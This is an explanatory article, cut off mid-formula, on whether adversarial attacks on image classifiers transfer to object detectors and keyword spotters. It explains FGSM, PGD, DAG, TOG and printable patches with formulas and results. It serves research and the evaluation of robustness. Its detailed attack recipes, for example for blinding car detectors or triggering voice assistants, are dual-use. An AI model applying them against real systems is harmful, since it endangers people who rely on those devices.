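# Do adversarial attacks on image classifiers transfer to object detectors and keyword spotters?

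## What is an adversarial attack, and what can it mean for one to transfer?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the input of a machine-learning model that makes the model give a wrong output. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and the change, usually too slight for a person to notice, is called the perturbation. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered the pixels in one set of photographs so little that the pictures looked the same, but AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled every altered picture an ostrich.

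AlexNet is a convolutional network. It slides small learned filters across an image and combines their responses, layer by layer, into features from which it computes a label. Researchers developed most of the standard attacks on classifiers of this kind, which give one label to a whole image. An object detector finds the separate objects in a picture and draws a labelled box around each. A keyword spotter is a small speech model that reacts to a few set words, such as the wake phrase of a voice assistant. Both often contain a convolutional network, so one might expect an attack on a classifier to transfer to them. Before testing this, researchers have to specify whether they mean the transfer of the method of attack or of what that method produces.

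### How an attack finds a perturbation

A classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights and written θ. Training software runs it on images x with known labels y and computes a loss L(θ, x, y), which is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The software then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, which measures how the loss would change if each weight moved a little, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker can instead keep a trained classifier's weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL. This gradient shows whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would raise the loss.

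The attacker also needs a limit, because replacing a picture of a dog with a picture of a cat would change the classifier's answer too. Usually, no pixel may change by more than a set amount, ε. This bounds the L∞ norm of the change, which is the largest change to any pixel value. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe two other common measures, L0 (how many pixels changed) and L2 (Euclidean distance), and concede that none of the three matches human perception perfectly. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, follow common practice and set ε at 16/255, about 6% of the range from black to white.

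The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction for each pixel, so every pixel moves up or down by the full ε in a single step. An ε of 0.007, which is one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image, was enough to make the GoogLeNet classifier label a panda a gibbon. Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a linear model. If the model multiplies n inputs by weights of average size m and adds up the results, moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by εmn. The shift grows with the number of inputs, even though no input moves by more than ε, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs.

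Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps where the fast gradient sign method takes one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ]

where α is the size of each step and Π is the projection, which pulls back any pixel that has strayed further than ε from the original. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better, and PGD has become a standard test of robustness.

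Three other kinds of attack come up often. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation that works by minimising the sum of a distance term and a term that rewards the wrong label, with a binary search to set the balance between them (*Feature Squeezing*, 2017). A universal perturbation is one fixed change that fools a model on most inputs, so the attacker doesn't have to compute a new one for each image. An adversarial patch confines the change to one region but lets the pixels there take almost any value, so someone can print it and stick it to an object. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) classes universality as generalisation across images and distinguishes it from generalisation across models. A perturbation can have either property without the other.

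These formulas apply to sound recordings as well as images, because a recording is also a list of numbers and a keyword spotter also has a loss and a gradient.

### Two things that can transfer

The fast gradient sign method, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack all need the gradient, and computing it directly takes the model's weights. An attack is white-box if the attacker has the weights and black-box if not, though papers differ on what to call an attack by someone who lacks the weights but can send inputs and see the outputs. Wang and colleagues call this black-box, while Zhang and colleagues call it gray-box and reserve "black-box" for attackers with no contact with the model. The attacker computes a perturbation on the source model (many papers say "surrogate") and then tries it on the target model (or "victim"). A "targeted" attack is one that aims at a particular wrong answer, and the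 term does not refer to the target model.

Method transfer means rerunning an attack algorithm on a new kind of model. For example, an attacker can run PGD with the detector's loss in place of the classifier's, computing a new perturbation from the detector's gradients or outputs. Perturbation transfer means taking a perturbation computed on the source model and adding it, unchanged, to the target model's input. In research papers, "transferability" nearly always means perturbation transfer. For instance, *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) formally defines it by whether an example that fools a source model also fools a target model.

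A detector can be highly vulnerable to an attack run directly on it but barely affected by perturbations computed on another model. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (2017) reports an experiment on two versions of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector. Both were trained on the same photographs, but one used a network called VGG and the other a network called ZFNet. The attack was an iterative gradient method that pushes many candidate boxes towards wrong labels at once. Perturbations computed on the VGG detector cut its score on a standard 0-to-100 accuracy scale from 69.14 to 5.92. Perturbations computed on the ZFNet detector cut the VGG detector's score only to 66.01, even though they cut the ZFNet detector's own score from 58.70 to 3.61 and were on average somewhat larger than those computed on the VGG detector.

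Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, found a similar gap with PGD itself. Their Faster R-CNN's score fell from 30.2 to 0.18 under direct attack, but only to 24.7 under a perturbation made on Mask2Former, a model that outlines objects and had a very different network. Attacks transferred much more strongly between other pairs of models in the same experiment, so a gap this wide is not a general rule.

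Transfer also depends on how the attacker makes the perturbation. Wang and colleagues attacked a convolutional classifier, ResNet-50, with I-FGSM, an iterated form of the fast gradient sign method that is nearly the same as PGD. The perturbed images fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time and a vision transformer, which has a different design, 7.5% of the time. GRA, a later method designed to transfer better, fooled the same transformer 46.3% of the time with the same source model and ε. A failed transfer may therefore be due as much to the attack as to the two models.

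A model may still be vulnerable even if a rerun attack fails against it. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to protect classifiers, cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then fooled distilled networks in two ways, with a stronger direct attack and with high-confidence adversarial examples made on an ordinary network.

### Who needs to know

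An attacker who wants to make the detector in someone else's car miss objects, or set off the voice trigger in someone else's speaker, usually doesn't have the model's weights. If the manufacturer used a published model, the attacker can download it and make a white-box attack. Otherwise, unless the device returns enough information to guide a search, the attacker has to build or borrow a source model, and whether the attack is practical depends on perturbation transfer. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) notes that an attacker who trains a model on separate data "relies somewhat on luck", and that the odds improve if the attacker can query the target and train a model to imitate it.

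A company that has tested its image classifier against PGD may instead want to know what it can infer from the result about a detector or keyword spotter with a similar network inside. Method transfer would mean that an attack can find those systems' own weaknesses, while perturbation transfer would mean that one altered input could make several systems fail together. Testing only with perturbations made for another model would overestimate robustness. Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier on small photographs to resist attack, and its accuracy was 64% against transferred perturbations but only 46% against a direct PGD attack.

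### Measuring success

The simplest measure for a classifier is the drop in accuracy between clean and altered images. Many papers report an attack success rate, which ought to mean the share of inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it, but they use different denominators. Wang and colleagues divide the number of misclassified adversarial examples by the total number of adversarial examples. Gu and colleagues define a "fooling rate" that counts only the examples that fooled the source model.

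The measured transfer rate depends on which images are counted, as an invented example shows. Suppose the target model misclassifies 50 of 1,000 images before any attack. The attack then fools the source model on 500 of the images, and the target model misclassifies 200 of those 500 and 60 of the other 500. These 260 errors include the 50 images it got wrong before the attack. The fooling rate is 200 out of 500, or 40%. The rate over all adversarial examples is 260 out of 1,000, or 26%. The rate among images that the target model originally got right is 210 out of 950, or 22%.

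Detectors need another measure because they return many boxes rather than a single answer. The standard one is mean average precision (mAP), the score used in the two detector experiments above. A box counts as correct only if its label is right and it overlaps the true object closely enough. mAP combines the share of boxes that are correct with the share of real objects that the detector found, and averages the result over object classes. An attack can lower mAP by making the detector miss objects, mislabel them, misplace boxes or add boxes where there is nothing.

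With any of these measures, some of the apparent damage may not come from the attack. In one test by Szegedy and colleagues, a simple classifier of handwritten digits got 22.7% of another model's adversarial examples wrong, but it also got 21.2% of the unaltered images wrong, a difference of only 1.5 percentage points.

Besides a clean baseline, the experimenter needs a control with random noise of the same size, because any disturbance of an image might cause some errors. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of identical design on separate halves of a set of digit images. Perturbations made on one network caused 100% error on that network and 5.9% on the other, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same strength, so they transferred only slightly. When the perturbations were enlarged by more than half, the error on the second network rose to 43%, while noise of the enlarged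 size still caused only 2.7%. The low error under noise indicates that the larger perturbations transferred and did not merely spoil the images.

Random noise has so little effect because its effects on individual inputs mostly cancel out when summed. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the expected effect of zero-mean noise on a weighted sum is zero. In their linear model, with n inputs and weights of equal size m, random changes of ±ε typically shift the sum by about εm√n. Changes of the same size whose signs match those of the weights shift it by εmn, which is nearly 400 times as much for 150,000 inputs.

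Shuffling the perturbation is a stricter control because it keeps the same values and changes only their arrangement. In the 2017 Faster R-CNN experiment, the perturbation that had lowered the VGG detector's score to 5.92 left it at 68.68 after its rows and columns were shuffled. Even a shuffled sum of the VGG and ZFNet perturbations left the score at 68.63. The perturbation borrowed from ZFNet lowered it to 66.01, a small but real effect of about two and a half points relative to the shuffled control.

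Results reported in different measures cannot be converted into one another. *AdvSerial* (2026), a study of patches against pedestrian detectors, reports success rates between 3.81% and 29.90% for patches trained on YOLO-family detectors and tested on Faster R-CNN. Chen and colleagues' borrowed perturbation lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 30.2 to 24.7, but this 18% loss is not an 18% success rate. The perturbation changed the whole image slightly, whereas a patch changes one region strongly, and mAP averages over every class of object and penalises misplaced boxes as well as missed ones. Two mAP figures can be just as hard to compare, because they may come from different detectors tested on different sets of photographs, as the 69.14 and the 30.2 do. File format can also matter. Wang and colleagues advise saving adversarial examples as ordinary image files before testing them on a target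 model, because some studies test pixel values that such files cannot store. The safest comparisons are within one experiment, with the same target model, inputs, ε and measure.

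## What do image classifiers, object detectors and keyword spotters have in common?

All three systems usually have the same two-part structure. A backbone, typically a stack of convolutional layers, turns a grid of numbers into features, and a head turns those features into the kind of answer the task needs. VGG, a 2014 network design named after Oxford's Visual Geometry Group, has served as a backbone in all three, so it is a convenient example.

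### From a photograph to one label

VGG-16, which has 16 layers, takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with red, green and blue values for each pixel. The first convolutional layer slides 64 filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels, across the image. At every position, each filter multiplies the values beneath it by its weights and adds up the results. The sums from each filter form a grid, called a feature map, that shows where in the image the filter responded strongly. The next layer applies its own filters to these maps, and so on through 13 convolutional layers, so later features depend on larger parts of the image.

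Pooling layers shrink the maps by keeping only the largest value in each 2-by-2 block. VGG-16 pools five times, which reduces the width from 224 to 7, while the number of maps rises to 512. The head consists of three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. They turn the resulting 25,088 features into 1,000 scores, one for each category in ImageNet, the photograph collection on which researchers usually train such classifiers. The category with the highest score becomes the label.

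### From a photograph to many boxes

A detector has to output a location for every object, and the number of objects varies from image to image. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren et al., 2015) uses the 13 convolutional layers of the image classifier VGG-16 as the backbone of its detector. Convolutional filters can slide over an image of any size, so the detector can take larger images than the classifier. The backbone's last feature map typically has about 2,400 positions, one for every 16 by 16 pixels, so the input image has about 600,000 pixels, twelve times as many as the classifier receives.

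A small network, the region proposal network, slides across this feature map. At each position it evaluates nine anchors, which are reference boxes in three sizes and three shapes, or about 21,600 boxes in all. For each anchor it computes a score for whether the box contains an object of any kind, and four numbers that correct the box's position and size. If the anchor has its centre at xₐ and a width of wₐ, and the corrected box has its centre at x and a width of w, the two horizontal corrections are

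t_x = (x − xₐ) / wₐ and t_w = log(w / wₐ)

For example, the network has to output 0.25 and about 0.69 to move a 128-pixel-wide anchor 32 pixels to the right and double its width. This step is called box regression.

The detector keeps a few hundred of the best boxes as proposals; Ren and colleagues report results with 300. In a second stage, the head uses the backbone's features from inside each proposal to choose a label and correct the box again. Several proposals often cover the same object, so a last step, non-maximum suppression, removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes any box with the same label that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the boxes that remain.

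*Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) introduced RetinaNet, a detector with no proposal stage that labels and corrects about 100,000 anchors in one pass. Its backbone is a ResNet, a classifier design with shortcut connections that add the input of one layer to the output of a later one. A feature pyramid on top of the ResNet combines the detailed maps of earlier layers with the coarser maps of later ones. The pyramid has five levels, from one position every 8 pixels to one every 128, and the head detects small objects on the fine levels and large objects on the coarse ones. Accuracy was low when Lin and colleagues used only the ResNet's final layer.

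*A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two other families of detectors. YOLO detectors also work in one pass, with or without anchors depending on the version. DETR passes the features to a transformer, a network that relates every part of the image to every other part, and outputs the boxes directly.

| Detector | Where its boxes come from | Removal of duplicates |
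|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Anchors, narrowed to a few hundred proposals that a second stage labels | Non-maximum suppression |
| RetinaNet | About 100,000 anchors, labelled in one pass | Non-maximum suppression |
| YOLO | One pass over the image; version 4 has anchors, the original has none | Non-maximum suppression in most versions |
| DETR | A fixed set of predictions, 100 in the original | None needed, because training matches each object to a single prediction |

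The original DETR has a ResNet in front of its transformer, so all four have a convolutional backbone. Faster R-CNN is the oldest design in the table, but after a decade of newer ones, *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* still describes it as a leading choice for accurate detection in driving, medical imaging and video surveillance.

 That 2026 study credits its flexibility with objects of different sizes and shapes.

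### From one second of sound to a keyword

The convolutional layers of a keyword spotter don't usually receive the sound wave itself. A fixed calculation, the front end, first turns the wave into a small grid. One second of sound at the usual rate is a list of 16,000 numbers, called samples. Zhang, Suda and colleagues (2017), in *Hello Edge*, cut it into overlapping frames of 40 milliseconds, with a new frame starting every 20 milliseconds. For a clip of length L, frames of length l and a step of s, the number of frames is

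T = (L − l) / s + 1 = (1,000 − 40) / 20 + 1 = 49

For each frame, the front end computes the sound's energy at each frequency and sums it within a few dozen bands. The bands follow the mel scale, which imitates human hearing, so they are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. The logarithms of these sums form the log-mel spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time along one axis and frequency along the other. Many keyword spotters then apply a discrete cosine transform to each frame, which produces mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). The first few coefficients capture the broad shape of the spectrum, and designers often drop the rest. The best networks in *Hello Edge* take ten per frame, so their input is a 49 by 10 grid, or 490 numbers.

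*Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting* (López-Espejo, Tan and colleagues, 2021) found that mel-based inputs were by far the most common, and that log-mel spectrograms work as well as MFCCs or better. It also cites an experiment with a simpler input, the variation of power over time, derived from the log-mel spectrogram. Storing each value in 2 bits (four levels) barely reduced accuracy, so keyword spotting evidently needs little of the detail in a recording.

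Once the sound is a grid, a network can process it much like a picture. *Speech Recognition* (2018) resized spectrograms to grey images of 28 by 28 pixels. The analogy has limits, because an object in a photograph stays the same object when it moves, whereas moving a pattern sideways in a spectrogram changes when a sound occurs and moving it up changes its pitch.

Most researchers train and test keyword spotters on Speech Commands, a public dataset (Warden, 2018). The second version has 105,829 clips of 35 English words from 2,618 speakers, each clip a second long or less. Volunteers recorded them on their own phones and laptops, because Warden wanted the noise and poor microphones of real use. In the standard test, a model sorts clips into twelve classes: ten commands such as "yes", "stop" and "left", one class for any other word and one for silence. Warden's baseline, a small convolutional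 network, got 88.2% right.

Designers of keyword spotters have borrowed heavily from image classifiers to improve their results. The early convolutional spotters had only one or two convolutional layers, but *An Experimental Analysis of the Power Consumption of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) measured a version with 1.37 million weights, which is a lot for a cheap chip. Zhang, Suda and colleagues adapted MobileNet, an image classifier for phones, into a depthwise-separable network (DS-CNN). An ordinary layer with 64 input maps, 64 output maps and 3-by-3 filters needs 64 × 64 × 9 = 36,864 weights. A depthwise-separable layer needs only 64 × 9 + 64 × 64 = 4,672, because it first applies one filter to each map and then mixes the maps at each position. Zhang and colleagues' smallest main model fitted into 38.6 kilobytes and reached 94.4% accuracy on the first version of Speech Commands.

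Other keyword spotters use the shortcut connections of ResNet. One popular example, TC-ResNet, slides its filters along time only and treats the audio coefficients as separate input channels, as an image network treats red, green and blue. It therefore differs from an image ResNet in structure as well as size.

Small convolutional networks remained the usual choice in 2026. In *Sub-Model Short-Term Memory Convolutions for Keyword Spotting Systems on Device*, Warlewski, Czeczko and colleagues (2026) built a spotter at Samsung with a VGG-style backbone and about 27,000 weights in total. They considered transformers too heavy for earbuds and watches. The largest twelve-class model in Sun and Gao's *CircleMatch* (2026) has only 6,694 weights and reached 96.2% accuracy on the second version of Speech Commands. It combines convolutional layers with a head that compares the features with learned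 templates for each word.

A live keyword spotter has to run its network repeatedly on overlapping windows of sound, because a word can start at any moment. Tests on single clips leave this stage out. Warlewski and colleagues put half a second of silence before and after each test word. Their VGG-style model got 49.8% right when it ran once a second, because many words straddled two windows, and 97.1% when it ran eight times a second.

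The device then averages each word's score over several windows and reacts only if the average passes a threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.8 and five windows score 0.95, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the average is 0.27 and the device doesn't react. Many systems also ignore further detections for a moment after the first, so that one spoken word doesn't count twice.

### Three meanings of a shared backbone

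Two systems may share only a layer design. For example, the Samsung spotter and VGG-16 have the same general arrangement of convolution and pooling, but they differ in depth and width and were trained separately on different data. The spotter's convolutional part has 8,785 weights, while VGG-16's has about 14.7 million.

Two networks are more closely related when they start from the same trained weights. Builders of detectors usually copy the backbone of a trained classifier, add a new head, then train the network further on pictures with labelled boxes, a step called fine-tuning. Ren and colleagues, for instance, gave random starting weights only to the layers they had added. Fine-tuning changes the copied weights, so the finished detector contains a modified version of the classifier's backbone.

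Keyword spotters seldom start from an image classifier's weights. López-Espejo and colleagues call random starting weights the normal approach, and designers who do reuse weights tend to take them from speech recognisers. Sun and Gao trained all their models from scratch. One obstacle is that weights from a network with millions of parameters don't fit into a network with a few thousand.

Larger audio networks can start from weights trained on images. The Audio Spectrogram Transformer (2021) begins as a vision transformer trained on ImageNet photographs and then continues training on spectrograms. Its designers averaged the first layer's weights for red, green and blue, because a spectrogram has only one channel. The model is not convolutional, however, and is far larger than the keyword spotters in earbuds.

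Two systems are most closely related when they share a frozen backbone, whose weights stay fixed while only the new head is trained. Given the same input, their backbones compute exactly the same features. Sun and Gao compare their models with one system that has a frozen backbone, TRILLsson, which puts a simple linear classifier on a frozen audio network. That network was trained on sound, so it shares no weights with an image classifier. Detector builders often freeze only the earliest layers and fine-tune the rest, so those detectors fall between systems with a fully frozen backbone and systems with a fully fine-tuned one.

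### Where the three systems differ

The inputs differ in size and in kind. The classifier receives 150,528 numbers, about 307 times as many as the 490 in the *Hello Edge* grid, and the detector receives about 1.8 million. In the linear model from the previous section, a sign-matched perturbation therefore has only 22 times the effect of random noise on the spotter's grid, compared with nearly 400 times on the classifier's image. An attacker who alters the recording can change 16,000 samples, which raises the factor to 126, but those changes have to pass through the nonlinear front end. A limit such as ε = 16/255 also has no direct equivalent in sound, since loudness and brightness are different quantities.

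The number of outputs varies even more. A keyword spotter with 12 classes returns 12 scores, and an ImageNet classifier returns 1,000. For COCO, a standard detection dataset with 80 object classes, RetinaNet computes 80 scores and 4 box corrections for each of about 100,000 anchors, or about 8.4 million numbers in total. To hide one object, an attacker may have to suppress many overlapping boxes at once.

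Training data and loss separate the systems further. ImageNet classifiers learn from over a million photographs with one label each, detectors from pictures with a labelled box around every object, and spotters from short recordings. Classifiers and spotters usually have the same loss, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. A detector's loss needs a second part for the boxes. For the region proposal network, Ren and colleagues write it as

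L = (1/N_cls) Σ L_cls(pᵢ, pᵢ*) + λ (1/N_reg) Σ pᵢ* L_reg(tᵢ, tᵢ*)

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability that anchor i contains an object, and tᵢ is the set of four corrections to its box. The starred values are the correct answers, the two N terms are averaging constants, and λ sets the balance between the parts. Because pᵢ* is 0 for background, only anchors that match a real object count in the second sum. An attacker can therefore try to change the scores, the box positions or both, a choice that doesn't arise with a classifier.

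RetinaNet uses a different loss because nearly all its anchors cover background. Lin and colleagues multiply the cross-entropy by (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gives the correct answer. At p = 0.9, this makes the loss 100 times smaller, so the confident, correct predictions that an attacker wants to overturn contribute little to the loss at the start of an attack.

The three systems process the network's output differently. A classifier just picks the class with the highest score. A live keyword spotter averages its scores over time, so a perturbation may have to last for several windows to have any effect. Most detectors run non-maximum suppression, and Nguyen and colleagues note that some attackers overload this step with false boxes to slow the system down.

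## Do attack methods built for classifiers work when rerun on object detectors?

Attack methods built for classifiers work on object detectors once the attacker changes the loss. The fast gradient sign method and PGD need only a loss to increase and its gradient with respect to the pixels, and a detector can supply both. Choosing the loss is harder than for a classifier, where the attack increases the loss for one label and succeeds when that label changes. A detector labels hundreds of overlapping boxes, so if the attack disrupts only one, the detector still labels the object correctly in the neighbouring boxes.

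The boxes also change during the attack. In a two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN, the region proposal network computes the boxes from the image, so altering the image changes them. An attack that makes the detector mislabel every original box may therefore fail because the detector labels the new boxes correctly.

### Dense Adversary Generation

The 2017 paper *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* addressed both problems with Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), the iterative gradient method that produced the Faster R-CNN scores quoted earlier. A detector classifies each proposal separately, so DAG treats one image as a large batch of classification problems and adds up their losses.

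Suppose the image X has N targets, each of them a proposal tₙ with a correct label lₙ. DAG assigns each target a wrong label lₙ′ by shuffling the list of classes once per image, so that every dog in a picture might get "sheep" and every car "bottle". The loss is

L = Σₙ [ f(X, tₙ, lₙ) − f(X, tₙ, lₙ′) ]

where f is the network's raw score for a label, before the network converts it into a probability. The attacker wants this loss to fall, because it is low when the wrong labels outscore the right ones. Each round has four steps:

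1. Run the detector on the current image and list the targets that still get their correct label. These form the active target set.
2. For each active target, compute the gradient of the wrong label's score minus the right label's score with respect to the pixels, and add these gradients into one array, r.
3. Rescale the array to r′ = (0.5 / ‖r‖∞) · r, so that the pixel with the largest change moves by half a brightness level out of 255.
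4. Add r′ to the image. Stop when no active targets remain, or after 150 rounds.

Unlike PGD, which uses only the sign of the gradient, DAG changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient at each step. DAG also has no fixed limit ε on the size of the perturbation. Its perturbations stay small because the steps are small and the attack usually stops early, after an average of 41 rounds for the VGG version of Faster R-CNN and 47 for the ZFNet version.

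DAG copes with changing proposals by attacking many more of them than the detector would normally keep. The region proposal network removes a proposal if its overlap with a better one (their shared area divided by their combined area) exceeds 0.70. DAG raises this threshold to 0.90 while computing the perturbation, which increases the average number of proposals per image from about 300 to about 3,000. It then keeps those that overlap a real object and already give its class some confidence. These proposals lie so close together that almost any new box on the altered image will be only a few pixels away from one that the attack has already made the detector misclassify. In experiments that varied the threshold, denser proposals produced stronger attacks.

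They tested four detectors on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 object classes. The last column gives the score after they shuffled the rows and columns of the perturbation.

| Backbone and training photographs | Clean mAP | mAP under DAG | mAP, shuffled perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFNet, VOC 2007 | 58.70 | 3.61 | 58.33 |
| ZFNet, VOC 2007 and 2012 | 61.07 | 1.95 | 60.94 |
| VGG-16, VOC 2007 | 69.14 | 5.92 | 68.68 |
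| VGG-16, VOC 2007 and 2012 | 72.07 | 3.36 | 71.97 |

Shuffling removed nearly all the damage on all four detectors. Extra training data improved the clean scores but made the detectors slightly worse under attack. DAG caused this damage without using the part of the loss for box positions. Attacking the labels was enough because a well-placed box with the wrong label still counts as an error in mAP.

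The paper also reports that detectors were generally harder to attack than segmentation networks, which label every pixel, and suggests that the number of possible boxes explains the difference. The average number of rounds gives little support for a difference in difficulty, since the attack took 32 and 54 rounds on the two segmentation networks and 47 and 41 on the two detectors.

### Attacking the detector's own training loss

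DAG needs region proposals, so it can't run on detectors that work in one pass, such as YOLO. A more general approach is to take the loss that the detector's builders minimised during training and raise it by changing the image. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, state that attack techniques for image classifiers are "not applicable" to detectors. Their own untargeted attack, however, is PGD with a detector's loss in place of a classifier's:

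xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ(L_obj + L_box + L_class)) ]

L_obj measures errors in objectness, the detector's estimate of whether a candidate box contains any object. L_box measures errors in the box's position and size, and L_class measures errors in the label.

A detector's loss has separate terms for objectness, position and label, so an attacker can choose what kind of mistake to cause. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) built a family of attacks on this idea, called *TOG* ("targeted adversarial objectness gradient"). To make objects vanish, the attacker replaces the correct answer with one that contains no objects, then lowers the loss. The position and label terms count only boxes that match an object, so only the objectness term remains. Raising objectness where there is nothing fills the image with false boxes. To mislabel objects, the attacker keeps the detector's original boxes as the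 desired answer but swaps their labels, for example from "stop sign" to "umbrella".

The Robust Adversarial Perturbation (RAP) attack comes closer to targeting box position alone than any of the TOG attacks. It lowers the objectness of Faster R-CNN's proposals and pushes their position corrections towards large, wrong values, so any object the network still proposes gets a misplaced box.

Chow and colleagues ran TOG on two versions of YOLOv3 and two of SSD, another one-pass detector. They used ten steps and an ε of 0.031 (about 8/255), half the limit common in transfer experiments on classifiers. The mislabelling column shows results for the variant that targets the label the detector considered least likely, and the last column shows results for a single universal perturbation used on all images.

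| Detector (VOC) | Clean mAP | Vanishing | False boxes | Mislabelling | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Darknet backbone | 83.43 | 0.31 | 1.41 | 1.73 | 14.16 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet backbone | 72.51 | 0.58 | 3.37 | 0.45 | 20.44 |
| SSD, 300-pixel input | 78.09 | 5.58 | 7.34 | 0.78 | 31.80 |
| SSD, 512-pixel input | 79.83 | 9.90 | 8.34 | 0.77 | 46.17 |

All the attacks computed for individual images brought mAP below 10. The universal perturbation, which was used in this experiment to make objects vanish, lowered mAP less, but still by at least 33 points on every detector. Because mAP falls whichever effect an attack is meant to have, it doesn't show whether the attack had that effect. Chow and colleagues therefore defined a separate success rate for each goal. The success rate for vanishing is the share of originally detected objects that no box covers after the attack.

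They also compared TOG with DAG and RAP, two attacks built for detectors, on the same Faster R-CNN, which scored 67.37 on clean images. The untargeted version of TOG lowered this to 2.64, DAG to 3.56 and RAP to 4.78. TOG was also the fastest, at 1.7 seconds per image against 8.0 for DAG and 4.0 for RAP. But TOG changed nearly every pixel, while DAG changed about half, and TOG's perturbation was nearly 30 times the size of DAG's by Euclidean distance. The experiment therefore shows that PGD works on a detector without any special treatment of proposals, but it doesn't show that PGD is more efficient than DAG.

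Unlike a classifier such as VGG-16, Faster R-CNN accepts images of different sizes, and a perturbation computed for one size may not work after the image is resized. Under TOG, the detector scored 2.64 at 600 by 600 pixels but 50.15 when Chow and colleagues shrank the attacked images to 300 by 300. Under DAG, whose perturbation is finer, it scored 62.89 at the smaller size, compared with a clean score of 65.33. Enlarging the images to 800 by 800 protected the detector much less, with scores of 3.86 under TOG and 13.75 under DAG. The very low white-box scores therefore apply to an attacker who knows what size of image the detector will process.

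Later experiments support this, including the 2026 test by Chen, Monteuuis and Petit in which PGD reduced Faster R-CNN's score almost to zero. Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, followed the gradient of the summed loss on YOLOv8, Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and a detector based on the Swin transformer. They changed only pixels inside the boxes the detector currently reported, and reran the detector every round to update those boxes. This handles changing boxes more simply than DAG's 3,000 proposals do. They report white-box success rates of up to 100%.

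### Patches

Adversarial patches needed more adaptation to work on detectors. The best-known patch for classifiers, from a team at Google, makes a classifier answer "toaster" whenever the patch is in view. In *DPatch*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) pasted it into a photograph, and Faster R-CNN still recognised all the objects. They show this as an example and report no mAP for it. Their explanation is that a classifier gives one answer for the whole image, so the patch only has to be the most conspicuous thing in it, whereas Faster R-CNN evaluates about 20,000 regions, most of which don't contain the patch.

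Liu and colleagues concluded that a patch has to attack box positions and labels together. They trained their patch, DPatch, toward a false answer in which the patch was the only object in the image, with a box exactly around it. Over about 200,000 rounds, they adjusted the patch's pixels to bring the detector's output closer to this answer. A 20-by-20-pixel patch in the corner of the image, trained to be detected as a television, reduced the mAP of a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet backbone from 75.10 to 0.98.

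The paper's results for the untargeted version are inconsistent, though the damage is severe either way. The text reports that mAP fell to 0 on both Faster R-CNN and YOLO, but the scores listed for the 20 classes average 2.90 for Faster R-CNN and about 3.4 for YOLO.

A more serious problem, which Lee and Kolter (2019) point out in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, is that DPatch never limits pixel values to the range between black and white, so a patch can contain "colours" that no screen or printer can produce. Their own attack uses the true answer instead of a false one and raises the detector's loss on it, which they describe as essentially standard untargeted PGD. They averaged over many images and random placements so that one patch would work on all of them.

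| Patch on YOLOv3 (clean mAP 55.4) | DPatch | PGD on the detector's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited pixel values, fixed position | 9.21 | 0.25 |
| Valid pixel values, random position, angle, size and brightness | 39.6 | 13.8 |

For the second row, Lee and Kolter also moved, rotated and resized the patches, so valid pixel values alone do not explain the rise from 9.21 to 39.6. The comparison within each row is fair, and PGD did much better in both.

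Lee and Kolter suspect that the false answer made DPatch less effective. YOLO divides the image into a grid, and the cell that contains an object's centre is responsible for detecting it. If the patch is the only object in the answer, one cell dominates the loss, and the detector can remove most of that loss by recognising the patch while still reporting everything else. When the loss is computed against the true answer, every cell responsible for a real object contributes, and the loss rises most when the detector misses them all.

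They also printed a patch on ordinary paper and held it in front of a webcam. The patch suppressed detections of objects that it didn't touch, including moving ones, though it had less effect on distant objects and failed on some that the detector had detected with very high confidence.

### Weaknesses that a classifier doesn't have

Some attacks on detectors exploit steps that a classifier lacks. An image classifier such as VGG-16 does the same amount of computation for every image. Non-maximum suppression, by contrast, takes longer the more candidate boxes it has to compare. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Overload*, model the time this step takes as

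T = s · (C² + B · C)

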